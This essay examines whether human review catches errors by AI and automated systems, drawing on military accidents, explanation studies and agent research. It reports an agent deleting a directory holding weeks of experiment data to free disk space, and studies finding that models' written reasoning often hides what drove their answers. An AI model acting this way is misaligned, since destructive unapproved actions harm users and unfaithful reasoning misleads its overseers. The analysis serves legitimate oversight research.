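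None of these definitions concerns whether the output is right. Humphreys mentions the old question of whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. For many instruments the answer is no, because someone can test them against a known quantity.

### Opaque systems and opaque errors

An *opaque system* is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. An *opaque error* is one that the reviewer cannot recognise from the output and the materials at hand. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

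A language model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, where every step must obey an explicit rule. A small program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Nobody can follow how the model found the proof, but the mathematician who asked for it doesn't need to, because the checker catches any faulty step. She still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she intended, since the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Testing a computer program written by a model gives weaker assurance, because a test exposes a fault only if somebody thought to test the case in which it appears.

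The formula for a court's risk score may be public and simple enough for a judge to work out by hand, adding points for youth and earlier arrests. But if the score wrongly marks a defendant as likely to reoffend, she can't recognise the mistake, because his future behaviour isn't in the file. If she detains him, she will never find out, because nobody can observe what he would have done if released. It is also unclear what counts as an error, since the score may be a fair estimate for people like him even if he is an exception.

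A benefits calculator that applies published rules might treat a claimant's monthly wage as a weekly one and refuse her claim. A clerk with her payslip can redo the sum and correct the result, because he can both follow the system and recognise the error. People seem to have this sort of case in mind when they promise that a human will check.

A neural network that identifies targets is the worst of the four. It might label a truck in drone footage as a rocket launcher. The operator cannot follow how it reached that label, and the footage is too blurred for him to judge the truck himself. But if a nearby patrol can check the truck, the error is no longer opaque, even though the network is still just as hard to follow.

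Whether an error is opaque therefore depends on who is reviewing it and what materials they have, so better materials can reveal it without any change to the machine. The risk score shows that a simple, open model is not always enough to reveal errors, because the judge understands the formula completely and still cannot detect them.

Knowing how a machine works also helps by telling a person where to expect errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers know to override it there. The user of a neural network may have no such rule of thumb, because the network can fail on cases that look ordinary. She then has to divide her attention among all the outputs or guess which ones need it.

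### How an error stays hidden

The simplest reason people miss an error is that the output looks plausible. Fok and Weld describe a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly labels one review positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the result, which praise the special effects and the theme. Those phrases are in the review and are positive, but the critic goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights will accept the program's answer. She would catch the mistake by reading the whole review, but then the program would have saved her no time.

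Plausible errors are a particular problem because reviewers look harder when something seems odd. Language models make oddness a weaker signal, since their errors can be as fluent as their correct answers.

An error can also stay hidden because the machine supplies the evidence used to check it, as it does for the air-defence officer. A caseworker, for example, might check a machine's recommendation to close a file by reading the machine's own summary of that file. If the machine overlooked a doctor's letter, the letter will be missing from the summary too, and the recommendation will be consistent with what the caseworker reads.

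Several explanations from one machine can agree with each other and all be wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on AI help for judging tutors' feedback, cites earlier research in which wrong pictures and wrong text together produced a "double misdirection". People were more likely to question the machine when the picture and the text conflicted.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to see, because a reviewer can inspect a false statement in a report but not something the report leaves out.

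### Dangers that a machine leaves out

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tried to measure such omissions. Shin generated 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air that was collapsing the lung. Four language models read every case under three instructions. One asked for all clinically significant findings, one for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and one for a report on the nodule only. Two of the four models then judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

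When asked for everything, the models reported the danger in practically every case. When asked for a work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the danger in 8 percent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. When asked for the nodule and nothing else, no model reported the danger, which is unsurprising. The work-up result is more worrying because a busy doctor could easily make that request without meaning to exclude anything. The models completed the work-up in 91 percent of these cases, so a reviewer who checked only what was on the page would usually have found competent work.

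Shin ran a similar test with pictures, pasting a small star or a faint disc onto chest images and telling four models to count pairs of ribs. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. The four models mentioned it in 79 to 96 percent of cases when told to describe everything. Two of the twelve original images turned out not to be chest X-rays, but removing them did not change the direction of the results.

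A further experiment suggests that short answers are part of the problem. Answers to a single narrow question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger, while answers to the open instruction averaged 1,770. When Shin asked three questions about the nodule, Haiku's answers grew longer and mentioned the danger 88 percent of the time. The OpenAI models also wrote more but still did not mention the danger.

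Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 never reported the danger under either of the narrower instructions, but it often used up its allowance before answering, which left only 9 usable comparisons for one instruction and 21 for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96 percent of cases, including 96 percent when the instruction warned that mentioning anything else would count as a failure. Shin suspects the difference comes from how the companies trained their models, which would mean the companies could fix it.

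Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by pointing out that instructions have the same effect on people. In a well-known experiment, 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. This comparison doesn't settle whether the models made a mistake, but that hardly matters to the reviewer. She receives a report in which every statement is correct and nothing seems to be missing, so she has nothing to override. She would have to look at the scan again with a broader question in mind, because if she looks only for the nodule, she may miss the danger just as the machine did.

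A second model can do some of this checking. Shin used one to check 24 of the cases for omissions, and it restored every missing finding. It also raised false alerts on 3 of 24 cases that contained no hidden danger. The second model had the original case description as well as the first model's report, and could hardly have found the omissions from the report alone.

Shin's percentages are a poor guide to what happens in hospitals. The study is a single-author preprint that used invented cases, and it gave the models the dangerous finding in text, which is much easier than spotting it on a scan. Several of the models were also at least a year old. But the study does show that a model can leave out something vital that it would have reported in response to a slightly different request.

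### Whether explanations help

Fok and Weld argue that explanations, which many people hope will expose a machine's errors, are useful to the extent that they make its answers easier to verify. The most common kind lists the features that most influenced an answer. For example, a risk score might come with a chart showing that age and earlier arrests counted heavily. In their view, such explanations rarely help with a decision, because they describe how the machine reached its answer, and the reviewer needs to know whether the answer is right.

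For example, a machine might report that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If it gives no explanation, the reviewer must either trust it or solve the maze herself, but if it draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds. NP-complete problems have a similar asymmetry, because finding a solution probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while checking a proposed solution takes far less.

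The check has limits even in a maze. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the reviewer knows the explanation is wrong, but another path may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is not much use, and Fok and Weld expect that the reviewer would need to see the shortest path to each.

Even an inaccurate machine can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine one that classifies only 10 percent of images correctly but whose explanations let a person see immediately whether it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate on her own accepts the correct tenth and classifies the rest herself, which raises her expected accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Someone who is 50 percent accurate would reach 0.55. These figures hold only if people are equally accurate on the images the machine gets right and those it gets wrong. If the machine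 is right only on images the person would have recognised anyway, the gain disappears.

To test their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and checked whether the person and machine together had outperformed both the person alone and the machine alone. They judged that the explanations in five of the tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, let people verify the machine's answer, and in all five the pair outperformed both. The pair did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it had also done so without explanations, when people saw only the machine's answer and its stated confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were public, so knowing which explanations had worked may have influenced which ones they called verifiable.

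A list of the features behind a program's decision can sometimes expose a gross mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. But most errors come with credible reasons. A program can also reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject it.

Studies in medicine look more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance, while four found no significant change. But most of them compared doctors' accuracy before and after they received both the machine's answer and its explanation, so the benefit of each can't be separated. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with both, but the explanation might have contributed nothing.

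*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a more informative experiment that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made the clinicians better overall at telling which recommendations to accept. But the review also cites this experiment as one of three that linked clinicians' reliance on the machine to over-reliance or similar biases, so the improvement does not mean that they caught every kind of mistake.

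Two papers from 2026 try to separate explanations from predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an experiment that reveals both to people in stages, and concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw a language model's explanations followed the machine more often than people who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came on items where the machine was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, such explanations make reviewers more likely to accept the machine's errors.

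Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People who had both a machine's output and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the output alone by only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A gain of 0.09 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.05, which could easily be chance, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest, so the weaker studies account for a good part of the apparent benefit of explanations.

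Haag also compared explanations that list influential features, give similar examples, or describe what would have changed the output, and found no significant differences among them. This is not evidence against Fok and Weld, because Haag did not sort the explanations by how well they let a reviewer check an answer. We would expect a small average gain if a few explanations help a lot and most do nothing.

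Explanations might work better if reviewers learned when the machine had been wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed 74 studies of people working with AI. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out which answers were correct. When people got explanations but no feedback on which answers were correct, the person and machine together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than whichever of them did better alone. When people got both, the two together tended to do 0.3 standard deviations better, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

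The idea is still plausible, because a reviewer who sees explanations and outcomes side by side can gradually learn what the machine's mistakes look like. A radiologist can often get this feedback from later scans or surgery, but a judge cannot get it for the defendants she detains.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many language models offer a newer kind of explanation, a *chain of thought*, in which they write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. It reads like a colleague's working notes, and a reviewer might assume that it shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it does.

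In the usual test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic that ran this sort of test on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the models' reasoning was faithful as little as 25 percent of the time.

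Some models write a long "thinking" text and a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer in 55.4 percent of its cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a wider gap for three models. With GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93.0 percent of thinking texts and in none of the answers. The figures were 97.8 and 3.0 percent with Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8 and 5.3 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These numbers come from a keyword search, which is a crude way to identify statements that a hint mattered. But the gap is so large that a reviewer who reads only the answers will miss most of what she could have learned from the thinking texts.

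Estimates of how often reasoning is faithful overall are less reliable. *Lie to Me* scored its results with two automatic methods, which gave rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent. Planted hints are also artificial, and a model may be more or less faithful in ordinary work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes other evidence that a model may keep writing long after its answer has stopped changing, in which case the later steps are for show. It also describes evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

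Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to verify a model's answer matters more than having a faithful account of how the model reached it. An accountant can use a model's written calculation of a tax bill even if the model had settled on the total beforehand, because she can check every line. A loan officer who reads three sensible paragraphs on why an applicant will default cannot check the prediction that way, and the reasons given may not have influenced it. Faithful reasoning matters more to someone who audits thousands of these predictions to find out what causes the errors, because reasons that played no part in the predictions would mislead her.

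## What complexity and speed do to a final human check

Reviewers who can recognise an error still have to do so before it causes harm. Danzig doubts that they often will, because decisions reach them too late and faults in complex systems combine in ways nobody foresaw. Accident investigations partly support him, but lack of time explains less than one might expect. In some of the best-known cases, people had several minutes, and the information they needed was on a screen in front of them.

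### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. He called these *normal accidents* because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. The parts of such a system interact in complex ways, so faults can combine into situations that nobody planned for and that operators can't quickly understand. The system also has *tight coupling*, which means that a fault spreads from one part to the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are fairly simple and the effects of a breach are well understood. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but there is usually time to fix a problem such as a timetable clash.

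*Machine Failing* explains why complexity and speed are so hard to manage together. When faults spread quickly, people need to follow central orders prepared in advance, but when faults are unfamiliar, the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is going on. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both. A person who gives final approval has the same problem on a small scale, because she may have a few seconds to apply a rule to a case that its authors never imagined.

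Other researchers replied that some organisations, known as *high-reliability organisations*, do manage it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers as examples. Their staff stay wary even when all is well, study small failures before they become large ones, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Authority can move from the centre to the front line and back as the situation requires.

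These two views are hard to test against each other. Perrow set no date by which an accident must happen, so a long safe record doesn't refute him. His critics can respond to any accident by saying that the organisation was not highly reliable after all. Much of the military evidence for high reliability also comes from operations such as non-combat flying, where safety did not have to compete with fighting. Hawley, the Army psychologist, accepts part of each view. He considers the accidents with the Army's Patriot missile system normal in Perrow's sense, and says that Patriot units have never met the standard of a high-reliability organisation.

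### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. A person is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, where Patriot fires unless somebody stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings. As the second jet began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the jet's pilot and navigator.

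The crew could have waited, and the inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. They also had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of query that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

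This looks like a normal accident, since several modest faults had to coincide, but correcting even one of them might have prevented it. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A minute is also long enough to ask headquarters a question if the link works. The error was opaque to this crew largely because of what they lacked, and more time would have helped mainly by letting the aircraft's movements reveal the mistake. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. They did what the Army asked of its reviewers and still missed the error.

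Commanders responded by adding a human check. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made the launchers ready. About ten days after the Tornado's loss, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the units below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor struck a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

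Perrow's theory fits this accident better than the first. Keeping the launchers on standby and running the system in automatic mode were each understandable choices, but together they meant that a precaution had the effect of an order to fire. Once the interceptor was in the air, the officer had only its flight time to abort. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight.

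The Air Force then required Patriot units to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. That slowed the decision enough for a proper check, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for units to ask permission. The rule protected friendly aircraft partly by preventing Patriot from doing much of its job. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

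### USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had better data than the Patriot crews and still shot down an airliner. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets at once and can guide missiles to them. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes.

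The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. It climbed steadily, stayed within its air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. But an operator also picked up, just once, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airfield. Someone announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the identification. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

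Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of the aircraft for roughly the last four minutes, while he was also directing the gun battle, with one gun jammed and the ship turning hard at 30 knots. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles but held off. When it was about 15 miles away and closing, a crew member began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The airliner was still climbing when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

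Rogers could not see the aircraft's altitude on the large screens he was using, so he relied on his air-warfare officer to report it. The officer had the altitude on a console directly in front of him. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Looking would have taken a second or two, so time pressure alone can't explain why he didn't. Everyone already expected an attack because of the gun battle, the warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend and the F-14 label.

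The reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because a hostile aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one was ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, the correct altitude would not have saved the airliner. Rogers needed positive evidence that the plane was civilian, and he had very little time left to get that evidence.

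Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, agree with Danzig that Aegis had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian. Crowe contradicts this, writing that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgment. The crew drew the wrong conclusion from its accurate measurements, but it had given no verdict for them to override.

The computer system may also have contributed to the error. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how two ships' radars had given the airliner different track numbers. The computer kept the number from the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, and gave the old one, 4474, to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. On this account, the crew's error was asking about the wrong aircraft more than misreading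 the display, and they had no alert that the number had changed. The official investigation did not settle why they reported a descent, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

According to the same history, the captain of the Sides had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture than his own, so this independent human check failed.

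### Air France 447 and the ironies of automation

On 1 June 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus crossing the Atlantic, made its speed readings inconsistent. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had been supervising it, suddenly had to fly by hand without knowing how fast they were going. Their responses put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

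A stall warning sounded, but Kahn and colleagues describe it as one of a flurry of alerts that made the situation extremely hard to understand. The pilots had a little over four minutes between the loss of the autopilot and the crash. They could probably have recovered by lowering the nose early enough. As on the Vincennes, the people in control had received the crucial information but could not pick it out from the rest or did not believe it.

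An autopilot arguably should stop flying when it has no trustworthy speed reading, so the handover was not a machine error like the Patriot's misclassification. But the designers relied on the pilots to take over in the rare conditions that the automation could not handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983 as an *irony of automation*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness she will need when it fails.

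After the crash, critics worried that Airbus's protections against pilot error had contributed to this loss of skill by making stalls so rare. A single accident can't show how much of the failure came from lost practice and how much from the confusing alerts. Automation can also make flying safer overall even if it makes the human check worse. If it cut emergencies from 100 a year to ten, but made pilots twice as likely to mishandle each one, there would still be 80 percent fewer accidents.

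Hawley points out that the obvious remedy, simulator training, is hardest to provide for extreme situations. He also argues that automation often increases the training people need, because an operator who must step in has to understand both the task and the machine. After Patriot's apparent successes in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. General Michael Vane later asked how the Army could keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

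### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Patriot and Aegis have nearly the same range of automation. Either can leave identification to people, recommend targets for people to engage, or fire by itself unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare them to show how much depends on the organisation.

In 2002, Army guidance told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, and their training consisted largely of rote drills. Even in semi-automatic mode, crews approved wrong classifications. The Navy preferred human decisions with its Aegis system and assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track. They could do so by hand even when Aegis ran automatically. A Navy training manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction and told crews to have other aircraft look at an unknown contact if they had time.

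The evidence is too thin to conclude that the Army's approach produced too much trust and the Navy's too little, each leading to its own kind of accident. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, and may reflect lessons from it. The officer on the Vincennes also trusted his colleagues more than he distrusted Aegis. And a handful of accidents in different wars can't show which approach is safer overall. But the comparison counts against the idea that the machine's speed alone decides what a human check can do, because the two services gave people quite different roles in systems with very similar capabilities.

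### Faults that begin in procurement

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many of the decisions that matter are made years before armed forces use a system, when officials and contractors specify its software. He says Perrow and his critics both start too late, by studying how armed forces run their systems. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which the customer fixes the requirements, the contractor designs and builds to them, and the people who will use the system try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

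Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted its display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into adding this kind of indicator. The official investigation never mentioned RCA, the company that built Aegis.

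Ding's evidence on Patriot is stronger. Testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it before the war, so the Tornado's loss is hard to describe as an unforeseeable combination of events. In 1991 a Patriot battery had failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in its software grew the longer the system ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

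Ding also describes a case that challenges the high-reliability view that experienced operators should be free to depart from procedure. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain did not understand some of the automated functions in its navigation system and got used to running it in a backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. In 2017 the crew lost track of who was steering, and the ship hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors.

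These cases don't prove that the waterfall process makes accidents more frequent. Most American military software was built that way, so most accidents would involve it even if other methods were no safer. Ding's one success story is a planning tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers repaired within 12 hours by working with its users. That was a single mission, and Ding acknowledges that a failure there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch. His account is more convincing on why final checks fail. If the designers leave out a display or bury a known fault, the person at the console has only a minute to deal with the problem.

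### How errors build up over a long task

Danzig's concern about compounding faults applies to AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent. The chance of finishing the task without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it would be about 90 percent. Differences in reliability too small to notice in a single answer therefore matter a great deal in a long task.

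In practice, steps are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents on programming, computer-use and scientific tasks, some of them 200 steps long. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The chance of a run with no mistakes is still 37 percent if the agent has a 1 percent chance of error at each step until its first mistake. But in the other 63 percent of runs, the agent builds on that mistake and makes more errors than it would if the steps were independent.

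The agents also recovered from some mistakes, solving the task in 30.5 percent of the runs in which they had made one. If that rate held for the 100-step example and every run without a mistake succeeded, about 56 percent of runs would succeed (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.305) instead of 37 percent. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Programming agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the software they were working on exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but recovered less often.

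### Approving an agent's finished work

In one of Rahman and colleagues' runs, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The project then built successfully, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. A reviewer who checked the finished project would have approved it, because she had no reason to look for a missing experiment. Even if she had rejected the project, that would not have restored the experiment.

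Danzig's objection that the decision comes too late applies here even though the reviewer was not rushed and could have taken a week. She checked only the result, and by then the harm was done, because the agent needed nobody's approval for the deletion.

Reading the whole record might reveal the faulty step. Two people separately marked the first mistake in each of Rahman and colleagues' runs and agreed fairly well on where it was, so these mistakes were often visible to a careful reader who had time and was looking for them. But doing this for every run would take much of the labour the agent was meant to save. Other AI models were poor substitutes for a human reader. The best of the six tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, found the first mistake in only 26.8 percent of programming runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. A small model that the researchers trained for this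 task did better, and newer models may too.

Ordinary users do less well than trained annotators. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

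*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar gap between confidence and performance. Its 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. The sample is small, but these participants could test the code themselves, which many reviewers cannot do.

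An organisation can instead make the agent stop more often. If each step is 99 percent reliable, ten steps have about a 90 percent chance of being free of error, and a person has much less to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 working systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But stopping every ten steps means ten approvals for a 100-step task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue, and note that the person is usually also trying to get her own work done with the agent.

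An agent's accuracy when working alone is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed a human review rate of 29.6 percent and the other needed 39.2 percent. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have underestimated the staff that the second system required.

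## When a reviewer lowers the error rate and when review raises it

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes, but she can also replace its correct outputs with wrong ones. Whether review lowers the number of errors depends on how often she does each and how often the machine is wrong.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as detecting the machine's errors among its correct outputs. They use signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. The approach also covers unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the reviewer should have caught.

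In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed some of an AI system's scores for teaching videos by at least two points, then asked twelve experts how far they agreed with each score. If we pick a changed score and a sound one at random, there is about a 77 percent chance that an expert agreed less with the changed one. This figure measures sensitivity, but the number of errors an expert would catch also depends on how strongly she must disagree before she overrides a score. If she overrides at the slightest doubt, she will catch more errors but also reject more correct scores.

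### The error rate after review

The machine's error rate is e. The reviewer overrides a share h of its wrong outputs (her hit rate) and a share f of its correct ones (her false alarm rate). If the decision has only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, every override turns a wrong answer into the right one or vice versa.

The machine's errors that she misses make up e(1 − h) of all cases. The new errors that she adds make up (1 − e)f. So the error rate after review is

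e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review helps if this is less than e, which means that eh must be greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives the condition

h/f > (1 − e)/e

Put simply, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. This hit rate is realistic, since the 639 people in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* caught an average of 54 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in a text. If the machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases, out of 1,000 outputs the reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 85 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10 to 8.5 percent.

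If the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from a machine that is wrong 1 percent of the time, on average she corrects 6 of the 10 errors and spoils 49.5 of the 990 correct outputs. Her review raises the error rate from 1 to 5.35 percent, although she is as good a reviewer as before. Her break-even point is a machine error rate of f/(h + f), or about 7.7 percent, where h is the share of errors she corrects (0.6) and f is the share of correct outputs she spoils (0.05).

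| Machine error rate | Error rate after review (h = 60%, f = 5%) | h/f must exceed | With h = 60%, f must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.75% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 5.04% | 999 | 0.06% |

A more accurate machine therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling errors from correct outputs, because she has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. As the machine's error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches her false alarm rate. If she wrongly rejects one correct output in twenty, the final error rate will stay near 5 percent however accurate the machine becomes.

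Real reviewers can have much worse ratios than 60 to 5. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice to steer left or right 75.3 percent of the time when it was correct and 56.6 percent of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 43 percent of the wrong advice (the hit rate) and about 25 percent of the correct advice (the false alarm rate). At those rates, review would lower the error rate only if the aid was wrong more than about 36 percent of the time.

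A sensible reviewer would become more reluctant to override the machine as it improved. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies signal detection theory to this adjustment. A person's best threshold of evidence depends on how common the signal is and how bad each kind of mistake is. If her machine is reliable, she should use two thresholds, requiring less evidence to agree with it than to contradict it.

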